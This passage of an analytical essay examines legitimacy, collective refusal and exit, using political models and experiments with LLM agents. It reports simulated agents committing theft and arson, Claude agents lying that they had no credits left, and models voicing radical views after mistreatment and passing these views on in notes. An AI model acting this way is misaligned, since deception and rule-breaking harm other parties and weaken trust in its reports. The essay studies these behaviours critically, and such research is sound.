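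The agents may have submitted without believing that the ruler had a right to command them. Agents with longer memories tended to settle under one ruler sooner, which Dai and colleagues attribute to their remembering the fights they had lost. Fear is enough to explain this pattern. The simulation also made submission permanent and didn't allow subordinates to refuse when their superior robbed them, so its rules caused part of the fall in resistance. Because revolt was impossible, the peace that followed does not show whether the agents would have supported their ruler if they had been free to leave.

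Choosing a ruler might make agents more willing to obey. According to Yehia and colleagues, Faulkner and colleagues (2026) added elections to the GovSim fishery, and groups with an elected leader did better and lasted longer than groups without a leader. This comparison doesn't show whether electing the leader helped or whether having any leader would have been enough. Testing that would require groups with a leader they hadn't chosen. Rehm's boats voted on their own laws, but the software enforced those laws, so their behavior can't show whether voting makes agents more willing to obey.

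### Traffic officers and burning cafés

*PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) examines when an LLM agent should break a rule. It simulates a town with streets, traffic lights and pedestrians, and gives each agent a fixed series of questions to answer before it acts. For one question, the agent gives a "legitimacy" score for whether the situation justifies breaking the rule. The agent considers whether obeying would cause real harm, whether the breach is as small as possible, and whether it could get the same result lawfully. If the score is below the agent's threshold, the agent is instructed to obey.

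This differs from the legitimacy of a ruler. A driver can think a police officer is fully entitled to direct traffic and still think it right to run a red light on the way to hospital. The experiment nonetheless includes a test of obedience to authority.

In an experiment by Yehia and colleagues, agents running on GPT-4o were in a café when a fire broke out, and the quickest way to safety crossed a red light. The agents broke traffic rules at 81% of their opportunities. The researchers then placed traffic officers at some of the crossings, with orders to hold people back. The agents obeyed them 94% of the time, even though crossing was justified by the agents' own scores.

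How often the agents obeyed, at apparent risk to themselves, depended on how close the officer was. They broke the rules at 5% of opportunities within three squares of an officer and at 65% beyond twelve. Agents far from an officer may have had no instruction to follow, and those closer may have obeyed to avoid being caught. The researchers had told the agents to treat detection as less likely when an officer was further away, so the pattern reflects the design at least as much as the model's own attitude to authority.

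Another scenario shows more about how other people influence agents. An agent who is 15 minutes late for a meeting reaches a red light just as scripted characters cross against it. Agents with a standard design, which lacked the legitimacy score, followed them 58% of the time, or 42% when a silent officer stood nearby. With no officer present, agents with the full PAVE design followed 4% of the time, but this rose to 39% when Yehia and colleagues removed the requirement to obey whenever the score was too low. So these agents, like the people in social theories of compliance, readily copied others unless their instructions prevented it.

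### Overworked agents

If fair treatment makes people more willing to accept a system, unfair treatment should make them less willing. Imas's *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* describes an experiment from early 2026 that looked for a similar effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. In each of 3,680 sessions, an agent played "Worker C" in a team of four and summarised a technical document.

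In half the sessions, a manager accepted the work quickly and gave clear feedback. In the other half, the manager rejected adequate work five or six times and said only that it still didn't meet the standard. The experimenters also varied whether the pay was equal, whether the manager was polite, and whether the agent was told that poor performers might be shut down and replaced. Each agent then answered a political survey on a scale from 1 to 7.

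After the repeated rejections, the models expressed less faith in the system's legitimacy. The largest change was in their agreement that society needs radical restructuring. Sonnet 4.5 also became more supportive of redistribution and labour unions, but the other two models did not. Unequal pay and a rude manager made little difference.

The average shifts were small, about 2% to 5% of the scale, or 0.1 to 0.3 points. Imas points out that Sonnet's shift was fairly large in standardised terms, at 0.6 standard deviations. A small shift can equal that many standard deviations because copies of one model give very similar answers.

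Imas attributes the change to the grinding nature of the work. But unlike in the easy sessions, agents in the difficult ones both had to repeat the task and got no explanation of what was wrong. Withholding an explanation is a textbook case of unfair procedure. To test whether the agents responded to the drudgery or to the arbitrary treatment, an experiment could have the manager ask for just as many revisions but give a good reason each time.

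The models may also have been playing the part of a mistreated worker, as Imas acknowledges, and some of their writing expressed suspicion that they were in an experiment. A survey about politics straight after an unpleasant job strongly hints at the expected answers.

Whatever produced these opinions, they are not evidence of disobedience, because the experiment didn't measure whether the agents worked less carefully, broke a rule or sabotaged a task. Imas thinks they might and planned to test it. An agent can also object to its rules and still advise following them. In a note to a future copy of itself, Gemini 3 Pro complained of arbitrary rules and of having no voice, but advised its successor to "simply execute the task as given" if it found no means of recourse.

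Such notes can pass an attitude from one agent to another. In a smaller follow-up of 320 sessions, agents wrote notes after their work, and new agents read them before doing the easy version of the job. The new agents who read notes from the difficult sessions expressed more radical views on average, even though their own manager had treated them well. The notes mostly described the working conditions and rarely mentioned politics.

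## How individual refusal becomes collective rejection

People who have lost faith in a government often keep obeying it because refusing alone is dangerous. Refusing together is safer, since an inspector who can fine one skipper can't fine forty at once. A governing system can therefore look secure for years while most of its members dislike it, and then lose their obedience within days.

### The first rebel and the fourth

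In *Modeling civil violence*, Epstein (2002) built a computer model of this process. About 1,120 agents, each following a fixed formula, share a grid of 1,600 squares with far fewer enforcers. Each agent sees only the squares near it, and either rebels openly or stays quiet. The enforcers arrest rebels they can see and never change sides.

An agent's grievance, *G*, depends on its hardship, *H*, and on the legitimacy of the regime, *L*, both measured from 0 to 1:

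*G* = *H* × (1 − *L*).

Hardship varies between agents, but legitimacy is the same for all of them. Grievance is hardship multiplied by one minus legitimacy, so the same increase in hardship causes more grievance when legitimacy is lower. If hardship rises from 0.4 to 0.8, grievance rises by 0.08 when legitimacy is 0.8 and by 0.28 when it is 0.3. At full legitimacy, hardship causes no grievance, which Epstein illustrates with Britain during the Blitz.

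The agent also estimates its chance of arrest, *P*, from the number of enforcers, *C*, and rebels, *A*, that it can see. It counts itself as one of the rebels:

*P* = 1 − exp(−2.3 × *C*/*A*).

The constant 2.3 gives a lone rebel facing one enforcer a 90% chance of arrest. The agent multiplies *P* by its own aversion to risk, *R*, which also runs from 0 to 1, and it rebels if

*G* − *R* × *P* > 0.1.

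Suppose an agent with a hardship of 0.8 and a risk aversion of 0.5 can see one enforcer and no rebels. Its risk is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. When legitimacy is 0.8, the agent's grievance is only 0.16, so it stays quiet. If legitimacy falls to 0.3, its grievance rises to 0.56, which exceeds the risk by 0.11, so it rebels.

At the same low level of legitimacy, an agent with a hardship of 0.5 has a grievance of 0.35, which is not enough for it to rebel alone. But every rebel it sees lowers its chance of arrest.

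| Other rebels in view | Chance of arrest | Grievance minus risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | −0.10 | stays quiet |
| 1 | 68% | 0.01 | stays quiet |
| 2 | 54% | 0.08 | stays quiet |
| 3 | 44% | 0.13 | rebels |

It joins when it sees three others, although its hardship and its opinion of the regime haven't changed.

Suppose four skippers are within sight of one another and of a single inspector. All have a risk aversion of 0.5, and their hardships are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. When the council's legitimacy is 0.32, all four obey. When it falls by 0.02, to 0.30, the first skipper rebels and the other three follow. The first rebellion makes it safe enough for the second skipper to rebel, the two of them make it safe enough for the third, and then the fourth joins.

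The outcome also depends on small differences between people. If the second skipper's hardship were 0.6 instead of 0.7, she would join only after two others had rebelled, so the first skipper would rebel alone. *Understanding the Dynamics of Violent Political Revolutions in an Agent-Based Framework* traces this idea to the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who proposed that each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person does. A riot can therefore break out in one town but not in another with almost the same average level of discontent.

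### Sudden and gradual losses of legitimacy

If legitimacy falls slowly, the inspector has time to stop the chain by arresting the first skipper before the second one notices. Suppose he jails every rebel for good. The first skipper rebels alone when legitimacy falls to about 0.31, and the second rebels alone at about 0.21. By the time it reaches 0.2, both are in jail and the other two are still obeying. If legitimacy instead drops to 0.2 in one step, the first two rebel together. Even if the inspector jails one of them at once, the other is enough to make the third skipper rebel, and then the fourth.

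Epstein's full model behaved the same way. When he lowered legitimacy from 0.9 to 0.2 in steps of about 0.01, no outburst followed, but a single drop from 0.9 to 0.7 caused a large one. He concludes that the speed of the fall matters more than its size, and that one big scandal should hurt a regime more than years of small ones. The comparison rests on two runs, and in both, jailed agents were never released. If jail terms were short, the angriest agents would return as angry as before and might find each other, so a slow decline could be less safe for the regime than it appears in these runs.

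Gradual cuts in the number of enforcers did eventually set off a rebellion. Fewer enforcers make rebelling less risky for everyone and are less likely to catch the first rebels before others join. Epstein compares this with Alexis de Tocqueville's observation that people who have long put up with an oppressive government may revolt when it becomes less oppressive.

Outbursts also happened when nothing about the regime changed, including its legitimacy. The number of rebels occasionally rose above 50, and the gaps between these outbursts averaged 60 rounds, with a standard deviation of 55. They happened because angry agents had gathered by chance where there were few enforcers. Some agents also rebelled when the enforcers moved away and went quiet when they came back.

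Epstein's model contains no government to overthrow and no organisation that could replace it, so it explains how open refusal spreads but not what the rebels do next. He doesn't try to measure hardship or legitimacy in any real society. Later versions relax some of his assumptions. *A dynamic model of nonviolent resistance strategy* adds peer pressure and lets legitimacy change over time, and Lemos (2016) adds a sudden collective loss of fear. According to *An agent-based model of urban insurgence*, Fonoberova and colleagues validated another version against crime data from 5,660 US cities. Crime data give only limited support to a model of collective refusal, because people can commit crimes such as burglary without others joining in.

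### Opinions that people hide

The skippers in this example respond to what the others do and cannot know what the others think. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, argues that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide their dislike while the opposition seems weak. He calls this preference falsification. Each person's silence makes the opposition look weaker to everyone else, so a government can seem unshakeable even when most people would be glad to see it go. A minor event that makes the opposition look slightly larger can then persuade enough people to speak up that the government's support collapses.

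The theory explains why revolutions surprise even the people who want them. Only weeks before the Russian Revolution of February 1917, Lenin told an audience that he would not live to see it, as Kuran points out in an interview with the online magazine Persuasion. Epstein repeats Kuran's account of how the revolution began. People in Petrograd were queuing for food because of rumours of a shortage, an employer had locked out 20,000 workers, hundreds of off-duty soldiers were on the streets, and women left their factories early to march for Women's Day. None of these groups had planned a revolution, but together they made a crowd large enough to be safe in. The tsar abdicated about a week later.

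The fall of the East European governments in 1989 surprised both their leaders and their opponents. In East Germany, mass emigration may have encouraged protest partly by showing how many people were unhappy.

However, a government's surprising collapse doesn't prove that people had secretly opposed it, because they may have supported it sincerely and changed their minds within a week. Asking them afterwards doesn't settle the matter, since former supporters then have a reason to say they always opposed it. The best evidence would be a secret ballot or an anonymous survey from before the collapse. Without that, explaining the collapse by preference falsification risks being as circular as explaining it by legitimacy.

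### Resisting a ruler together

Even when everybody knows the council is unpopular, each skipper has to guess whether the others will act. Suppose the council imposes an unlawful levy of 2 fish on every skipper. The skippers of the north and south shores can defeat it only if both groups resist. A skipper who resists loses 1 fish if the other shore resists too, and 3 if it doesn't, because the council then also collects the levy. A skipper who pays loses 2.

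If *q* is the chance that the other shore will resist, a skipper who resists can expect to lose *q* + 3(1 − *q*), or 3 − 2*q*. This is less than 2 only when *q* is greater than a half. So the skippers might all pay the levy even though they would all prefer to defeat it, because each shore doubts that the other will resist.

The council can make resistance less likely by treating the two shores differently. If it takes 2 fish from each northern skipper and gives 1 to each southern one, the southerners do better by not resisting. The political scientist Barry Weingast argued in 1997 that rulers can survive by abusing some citizens with the support of others. Citizens can prevent this if they agree in advance on limits the ruler must not cross and each group defends the other when he crosses them. A constitution can set these limits, so that both groups know when to act.

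This is another reason a sudden abuse is riskier for a ruler than a gradual one. If the council suddenly imposes a levy without the vote its rules require, people on both shores know that it has broken the rules, and each group knows that the other knows. If the levy instead creeps up by a tenth of a fish each year, there is no single moment when both groups recognize the abuse. But the agreement between the two groups depends on trust. If the southern skippers think the northerners would abandon them next time, they have little reason to help now.

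### Bad years and democratic reform

In these arguments, collective rejection starts with a fall in legitimacy or a visible abuse. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson proposed in 2001 that a temporary shortage can also start it, because people have less to lose by fighting their rulers when incomes are low.

Suppose the council collects a lawful but unpopular levy each season, and ending it for good is worth 4 to each skipper. A revolt would end the levy but cost each skipper half a season's income, a loss of 5 in a normal season and 2 in a bad one. The skippers therefore put up with the levy in normal seasons. In a bad season, revolting would leave each of them 2 better off, so the council has to respond. It could suspend the levy for the season, but that is worth only 1 to each skipper, less than they would gain by revolting. It could promise to abolish the levy, but the skippers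 know that a revolt will cost them 5 again next season and the council will then be able to bring the levy back. The council can solve this commitment problem by giving the skippers a vote on all future levies, which is harder to take back than a promise.

In this theory, a shortage changes the governing system without anybody having to reject it, as long as the threat of revolt is believable and the rulers give way in time. It also matters that the shortage is temporary, because if incomes stayed low, the skippers would still have little to lose by revolting and could go on extracting concessions without a vote.

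Brückner and Ciccone (2011), in *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity*, tested the theory on sub-Saharan Africa between 1980 and 2004. Many of the region's economies depend on farming, so a dry year lowers incomes for reasons that have nothing to do with politics. Madagascar, for example, moved from autocracy to free elections after a severe drought in 1990, and droughts also preceded competitive elections in Mali in 1992 and a multiparty constitution in Mozambique in 1994. But many African governments held elections in the early 1990s, after the Cold War ended, so Brückner and Ciccone compared each country with its own trend and removed any change that affected the whole region in a given year.

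When a country's rainfall was 10% lower, its income per person was about 0.8% lower that year, and its democracy score rose the next year by an average of 0.146 points on a scale from −10 to 10. A temporary 1% fall in income raised the chance of a transition to democracy by an estimated 1.3 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 3.6% a year. In countries where farming made up a smaller part of the economy, rainfall had no clear effect on income or democracy, which suggests that rain mattered because it affected incomes.

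The evidence is suggestive but not strong. The estimated effect of rain on the democracy score is only about twice its standard error, so it just passes the usual test for statistical significance. The result also depends on how rain is measured. Brückner and Ciccone acknowledge that they find no significant effect on incomes in this period with another set of rainfall data, and they blame this on a shortage of working rain gauges. If they use the year-to-year change in rainfall instead of its level, the effect on democracy can be positive, negative or absent, depending on the measure of democracy. They argue for using the level because the theory concerns years that are bad compared with what people expect in future.

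Rain might also affect politics directly. Floods can block the roads that protesters need, and droughts can lead rural families to send their young men to the cities, where it is easier to organise. Even if low incomes are the cause, they may work differently from how Acemoglu and Robinson describe. An older explanation, which Brückner and Ciccone trace to Seymour Martin Lipset and Samuel Huntington, is that autocrats lose legitimacy in recessions because people take them as a sign of incompetence. In Epstein's terms, a drought could raise *H*, lower *L* or do both. A country's democracy score doesn't show which of these happened, or whether anyone refused to obey. It records the new institutions, which rulers may have granted before any protests began.

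### A tax in Minecraft

LLM agents make it possible to watch refusals directly. In an early attempt, *Project Sid* (2024) placed agents in the video game Minecraft under a constitution that required them to pay tax. The agents included 25 taxpayers who could vote, an election manager, and three influencers who argued for or against the tax throughout. Halfway through each 20-minute run, the taxpayers could amend the constitution, except in a comparison condition where it stayed fixed.

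The comparison separates refusal from lawful change, because taxpayers who pay less while the constitution is frozen are breaking a rule that still applies. There were no police, so fear of punishment can't explain why an agent paid. The experiment also could not test Epstein's mechanism, in which each refusal makes the next one safer, because no refusal risked punishment in the first place. *Project Sid* repeated each configuration only four times, with models that are now old.

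### Five towns

*Emergence World* describes a much longer simulation that the AI company Emergence AI ran in 2026. It had five towns, each with ten agents, and ran for about 15 days. In each of four towns, a single model controlled all the agents, while the fifth town had a mixture of models. All five had the same roles, rules and starting resources. Agents lost energy constantly and died if it ran out. To restore it, they needed credits, which they could steal or earn by persuading the others that they had done something useful. They could also pass laws with 70% of the vote. The table shows how many punches, thefts and acts of arson the agents carried out in one run of each town.

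| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |

All the Grok agents died within about four days. In the accompanying paper (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026, *Emergence World*), the violation counts for each agent in the mixed town add up to 237, not 352.

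The instructions described these acts as illegal, and nothing forced the agents to commit them, so most of the crimes seem to meet the test for rejecting a rule. But the instructions also gave the agents reasons to break the law. They listed punching someone as a way to gain influence, while adding that violence was criminal. The arson tool's description included the words "use it only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which an agent playing a vengeful character could have read as permission.

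### Did refusal spread in the mixed town?

Emergence AI claims that Claude agents, which were peaceful among themselves, began to intimidate and steal in the mixed town. This suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from the agents around it.

The details support a much narrower claim. One of the mixed town's two Claude agents committed no violations. The other, Kade, committed three in 4,122 actions, one threat and two robberies. All three were on the tenth day and against Flora, a Gemini agent that had burned down Kade's home twice. If Kade had learned that theft was normal, it should have stolen from other agents too. Its violations look more like retaliation, and the all-Claude town had no crimes to retaliate against. Flora and another Gemini agent committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 violations, so lawbreaking there stayed highly concentrated and did not spread as it does in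 Epstein's model.

Mixing the models may have reduced crime. Violations made up 4.6% of the Grok agents' actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. The Gemini agents' rate fell from 5.3% to 4.2%. Akkil and colleagues suggest that law-abiding neighbours restrained the Grok agents.

That could be right, but the Grok agents also had different roles in the two towns. In their own town they filled all ten roles, including a "conflict mediator" whose instructions recommended physical confrontations. In the mixed town they filled only three, and the mediator was a Gemini agent. Akkil and colleagues reply that the model matters more than the role, since in the same role 0.07% of Claude's actions were violations, compared with 3.6% of Grok's. This shows that models differ, but to show that neighbours matter, they would need to compare the same model in the same role in both towns, as they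 did for Kade.

The towns don't provide evidence about scarcity either, because they all started with the same resources and only the models varied. Akkil and colleagues say the platform can stage a sudden shortage, but they didn't include one in this comparison. The Gemini agents committed the most crimes and none of them died, while the GPT-5-mini agents committed two crimes and all died within a week because they didn't do what they needed to do to survive. These results don't fit the headline of Live Science's report on the study, *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, which gives survival as the motive.

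Emergence AI ran each town "several times" but doesn't give the exact number, and it reports figures from one representative run of each. It says the general pattern was the same every time, and it makes no causal claims about the models. It also used cheaper models rather than their developers' best.

A count of crimes also leaves out some dishonesty. Agents in the all-Claude town sometimes told others that they had no credits left and would soon shut down, when they still had some. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such messages against the town's records, more than in any other town, although many repeated the same lie to several agents.

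The simulated red light described earlier is better evidence that LLM agents copy one another's refusals. Researchers could run a similar test in these towns by keeping the model and the roles fixed, adding scripted lawbreakers one at a time, and recording when the other agents join in. Repeating the test with less energy available would show whether shortage makes agents join after seeing fewer lawbreakers.

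Even the most lawless town kept using its government. Its Gemini agents committed 683 crimes, repeatedly breaking the rules against violence, theft and arson. Meanwhile, they continued to propose and vote on laws, a process that could have changed those rules, and added 12 articles to their constitution.

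## Leaving one governing system for another

Each of Emergence AI's towns had only one government, so an agent that disliked it had nowhere else to live. People can often move. For example, a skipper who objects to her council's levy can move to a lake with a different council, and she breaks no rules by doing so if the rules allow members to leave.

### What a move is worth

Suppose a skipper earns 3 a season on her own lake and could earn 4 on the next one. She values each season's earnings at 0.9 of the previous season's, so an extra 1 every season is worth 10 to her. Towing her boat there costs 6, and she would lose her share of the harbour, worth 5, because the council doesn't let members sell. The move would cost 11 in all, so she stays. If the council let her sell her share for 3, the cost would fall to 8 and she would go.

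A shortage can make her more or less likely to leave, depending on whether she would face the same risk elsewhere. If her business has only an even chance of surviving each season wherever she fishes, the weight she gives the future falls to 0.45. The extra income from moving is then worth less than 2, which doesn't cover the cost of towing, so she is less tempted to move than before, though more tempted to cheat. If she faces this risk only on her own lake, staying is worth about 5.5 and moving is worth 40 before costs, so she should leave at once.

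Her choice also depends on who else goes. Suppose nobody fishes the next lake yet, and the skippers who move there would have to split the 12 it costs to run a harbour each season. Each skipper would catch fish worth 6 a season, so three skippers would make a profit of 2 each, six would make 4, and twelve would make 5. A skipper who makes 3 at home gains by moving with five others but loses by moving with only two. Twelve skippers could therefore all prefer to fish the new lake together but stay where they are because each is waiting for the others to move.

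### What exit does to those who stay

Skippers' ability to leave limits what a council can take from them, even if nobody moves. If moving costs each skipper the equivalent of 1 a season, the council can charge up to 1 more than its neighbour before anyone leaves. If a new canal between the lakes cuts that cost to 0.2, a council that was charging the full 1 extra has to reduce it to 0.2 or lose its members. But this protects only skippers who are able to move, and a council that can set a separate levy for each boat may charge more to those whose boats wouldn't survive the trip.

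People leaving can also help a bad ruler by removing his angriest subjects. In the example based on Epstein's model, four skippers rebelled when the council's legitimacy fell, because the first skipper's rebellion made it safe enough for the second to join. If the first had already moved away, the second would have had to rebel alone. Her grievance would have exceeded her risk by only 0.04, less than the 0.1 she needs, so she and the other two would have stayed quiet. But departures can encourage protest too, as they did in East Germany.

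The people who leave may be the ones who kept the system working, like the parents in Hirschman's example who took their children out of a declining school. The same thing can happen in a public goods game where eight players start with 20 tokens each, and the pot is multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. If four players put in 10 tokens each and the other four put in nothing, the contributors end with 18 tokens each and the free-riders with 28. If the contributors leave and form their own group, they end with 26 each and the free-riders with 20.

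The free-riders then have a good reason to follow the contributors. If they do and still give nothing, the contributors are back to 18. The new group will last only if it can keep free-riders out or make them contribute.

### Moving to a group with fines

Gürerk's *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (2007) reports an experiment that he, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach had published in *Science* in 2006. It tested whether fines are enough. Eighty-four people, in groups of twelve, played 30 rounds of a public goods game with the same amounts as above. At the start of each round, every player chose between two communities, each with its own pot. After contributing, everyone received another 20 tokens. In one community, members could spend these on each other, and each token either took 3 from another member or gave that member 1. In the other, members kept the tokens.

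If everybody contributed everything and nobody paid to fine anyone, each player would earn 52 tokens a round. If nobody contributed, each would earn 40.

| | Community with sanctions | Community without |
|---|---|---|
| Players choosing it, first round | 36.9% | 63.1% |
| Players choosing it, last round | 92.9% | 7.1% |
| Average contribution, first round | 12.7 | 7.3 |
| Average contribution, last round | 19.4 | 0 |
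| Average earnings, first round | 38.1 | 44.4 |

At first, the community without sanctions, which the majority chose, paid better. Free-riders earned 49.7 tokens there and 30.2 in the community with sanctions, where members fined them heavily. But the free-riders in the community without sanctions soon had few contributors to benefit from. From the fifth round on, players who gave generously under sanctions earned more than those who gave little or nothing without them.

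The same players behaved differently after they moved, so generous people finding each other can't be the whole explanation. About 80% gave more after switching to the community with sanctions, and 27% went from giving nothing to giving everything. About 71% gave less after switching back.

Someone still had to pay to impose the fines. In a community of twelve, each token in the pot returns 0.13 tokens to the player who gave it, so a free-rider gains about 17.3 tokens by keeping all 20. It takes six fines to cancel that gain. One member who imposes them alone loses 6 tokens, but if five members share the job, each loses little more than 1. A self-interested player would leave the fining to others, but about 63% of players always fined somebody as soon as they moved in. By the last ten rounds few fines were necessary, and generous players who punished earned under 2% less than generous players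 who didn't.

In a later experiment, Gürerk found that fines did more than rewards to sustain contributions. A community with fines alone performed as well as one with both, while contributions in a community with rewards alone started fairly high and then fell to a low level. Rewards mostly went to people who were already contributing.

The result has since held up in a much larger test, reported in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the original experiment in 2019–21 with 1,008 people in seven European cities. In the last round, the share choosing sanctions ranged from 63.9% in Oxford to 96.5% in Zurich. Five of the seven labs met every criterion the researchers had set in advance. In Oxford and Warsaw, players under sanctions didn't clearly earn more than the others in the last round. More than half the players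 in every city chose sanctions from the start, so the early reluctance seen in the original experiment didn't recur.

These players faced almost none of the obstacles that keep the skipper at home. Moving was free, they could go back the next round, they kept what they had earned, and they could see how both communities were doing. The experiment shows which system people choose when leaving is easy, but not how hard leaving would have to be before they stayed with a worse one.

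### AI agents given the same choice

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted the experiment for LLM agents. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds, with the pot again multiplied by 1.6 and a fine of 3 for each token spent. The agents saw anonymous results from both communities but couldn't talk to each other. The last five rows of the table show reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

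| Players | Choosing sanctions | Average contribution, out of 20 | Fines per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.9% | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 14.3 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.9% | 14.9 | 0.50 |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 0.60 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 47.6% | 9.2 | 0.08 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 42.9% | 9.3 | 0.22 |
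| o3-mini, medium effort | 100.0% | 11.1 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 70.5% | 12.6 | 0.88 |

The human figures are not strictly comparable with the models'. The 92.9% is for the last round, while the models' shares are averages over all rounds. The 18.3 covers only people in the community with sanctions.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models cooperate less, and o1-mini fits that description. It usually avoided sanctions, and in one round it explained that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. But o3-mini at medium effort chose sanctions every time, which no other model did. It then steadily contributed about 11 tokens a round, so an agent can choose to live under sanctions without being especially cooperative.

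The three o3-mini rows also conflict with the paper's title, because the model contributed more at each higher level of effort. Yet its average earnings fell from 43.7 tokens at low effort to 41.5 at medium and 37.0 at high. The last figure is below the 40 tokens it would have earned if every copy had contributed nothing. Fines are the likely cause, because each one destroys four tokens, the one spent and the three taken, while a reward moves one token from one agent to another.

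The models that cooperated best hardly used fines. They handed out rewards instead, which had failed to sustain contributions among people. In a single run where a fine took only 1 token instead of 3, Llama still contributed 18.8 tokens on average. So the threat of fines probably wasn't why Llama contributed, and its near-unanimous choice of sanctions is little evidence about whether it needed them.

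The wording of the game may have influenced the choice too. The original prompt labels the second stage as only for the community with sanctions. An alternative version, which describes the game as a community project, offers that community 20 extra tokens in the second stage and doesn't mention any for the other community. The recorded earnings imply that members of both communities received the tokens. An agent that took the prompt literally would have expected to gain 20 tokens a round by joining the community with sanctions, more than the 12 that full cooperation could add, although the results of earlier rounds should have corrected this expectation.

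All these runs date from January to March 2025, and developers have since released far more capable models. How those would choose between the two communities is unknown. The nearest evidence is a benchmark by Affonso (2026), which Teo (2026) describes in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*. The benchmark ran 25 models through 38 games and found a 48-fold difference between the least and most cooperative. The models also stopped cooperating in the last round when they knew it was the last. Because the models differed so much, a model's choice of community probably depends more on which model it is than on whether it reasons.

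### Fines with no way out

In Teo's own experiment, agents could fine each other but could not leave. Four copies of Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models, played ten rounds of a public goods game with or without fines. In the human study that Teo used for comparison, fines raised last-round contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20. The agents' contributions were 0.3 to 2.3 tokens lower with fines at all six model sizes tested.

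Part of the problem was that, at three of the model sizes, agents that contributed more received more fines, which discourages the behaviour that fines are supposed to protect. The largest model fined low contributors, but its contributions didn't rise either. Teo argues that these models settle on a level of contribution that suits the type of game and don't revise it as the game goes on. If so, even well-aimed fines won't change how much they contribute.

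The study is a working draft by a single researcher. Its software also recorded any reply it couldn't parse as a decision to fine nobody, so the agents may have tried to punish more often than the results show. Still, the study suggests why exit may have mattered in Gürerk's experiment. The community with sanctions began with volunteers, who contributed more than average and mostly fined free-riders. Moving allowed these people to find each other. Identical copies of one model have much less to gain from sorting themselves this way.

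### Who sets the cost of leaving

The designers of a society of agents decide whether agents can leave it, who may communicate, and who acts first (Chupilkin, 2026). In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin argues that researchers should vary such rules as carefully as they vary models and prompts.

In the supporting experiment, four buyers and four sellers, all run by the same model, traded under five sets of market rules, while the value of the goods to each agent stayed the same. Averaged over four models, the agents realised 88.6% of the possible gains when a central procedure matched sealed bids, but only 56.4% when they bargained in random pairs. Buyers got 83.7% of the gains when sellers posted prices and 14.3% when buyers posted them. Chupilkin didn't vary the right to leave, so the results support the general point about rules but don't measure the effect of exit.

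The other experiments with AI agents don't measure it either. Borah's peasants and the subjects in *Artificial Leviathan* could not leave their ruler, while the agents in *Corrupted by Reasoning* could leave at no cost. A better test would charge a fee for moving and change nothing else. In Gürerk's game, a player gains 12 tokens a round by leaving a community where nobody contributes and joining one where everybody does. A fee of 60 tokens would take five rounds to recover, so a self-interested player should pay it early in the game and refuse near the end.

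### Leaving by making a copy

When a system consists mostly of records, people can leave it by copying the records. The users of Steem did this in 2020. Steem is a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain together) that stores a social network's posts, votes and token balances. Token holders elect "witnesses" to run it, and votes are weighted by the number of tokens each holder has.

In February 2020, the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought Steemit, the company behind the Steem network. The purchase gave him roughly a fifth of the network's tokens, enough to swing elections for the witnesses who operated it. The witnesses froze those tokens. In early March, several cryptocurrency exchanges used their customers' deposits to vote for Sun's candidates, who replaced the leading witnesses and lifted the freeze.

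Sun's opponents had lost the vote, so they planned to leave together. The Block's *Steem community plans hard fork to expel Justin Sun’s Steemit* (2020) describes their new chain, Hive, as a direct copy of the old one with a few small upgrades. They launched it on 20 March. According to Coin Bureau's *Hive Review*, Hive copied every account and post, and most users received as many Hive tokens as they held on Steem. They also kept their Steem tokens, so they could try the new system without giving up the old one.

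Hive's founders left out the company's tokens. They also gave no tokens to people who had backed Sun, penalising them for votes that Steem's rules had allowed. FXStreet's *Hive continues independence push as Steem stakeholders migrate to new chain* (2020) quotes Dan Notestein, who worked on the split, on how they drew up the list of excluded accounts. A program searched the voting record for accounts that had supported at least two of Sun's witnesses, and skipped small accounts to avoid mistakes.

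Copying the ledger gave both sides the posts and the accounts, but it couldn't settle who was entitled to the company's tokens, which were valid on Steem and didn't exist on Hive. It also couldn't copy the readers and token buyers who made any of the tokens valuable. Hive's supporters still had property on Steem's ledger, which their opponents controlled. In May 2020, an upgrade to Steem took tokens worth about $5 million from dozens of accounts, including those of some prominent Hive supporters. Leaving is even harder for fishers because they can't copy a lake, so skippers who set up a second council usually have to share the water with the first.

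The day before the split, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wrote that if Hive overtook Steem, it would strongly demonstrate that the community was in charge and couldn't be bought. Sun replied, according to ForkLog, that he was waiting to see whether Ethereum Classic would overtake Ethereum. The two had split in 2016, when most of Ethereum's users altered their ledger to recover stolen funds and a minority kept the original. When leaving is this easy, the number of people who move is good evidence of which system they prefer, but it doesn't show who had the right to the frozen tokens.

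## When two authorities claim the same agents

Two councils that share a lake may both claim the same skippers. Suppose the old council still limits every boat to 5 units of fish a round, while the breakaway council orders every boat to land at least 6 so it can fill a common store. A skipper who answers to both will break a rule whatever she does.

Two systems conflict over an act when one requires what the other forbids. Rules can differ without conflicting. If two councils set catch limits of 5 and 4 for the same lake, a skipper who lands 4 complies with both. Two systems can also conflict when their rules are identical. If both councils set a limit of 5 and each claims final authority over how much anyone may take from the lake, their claims conflict, but nobody has to choose between them until one council changes its limit.

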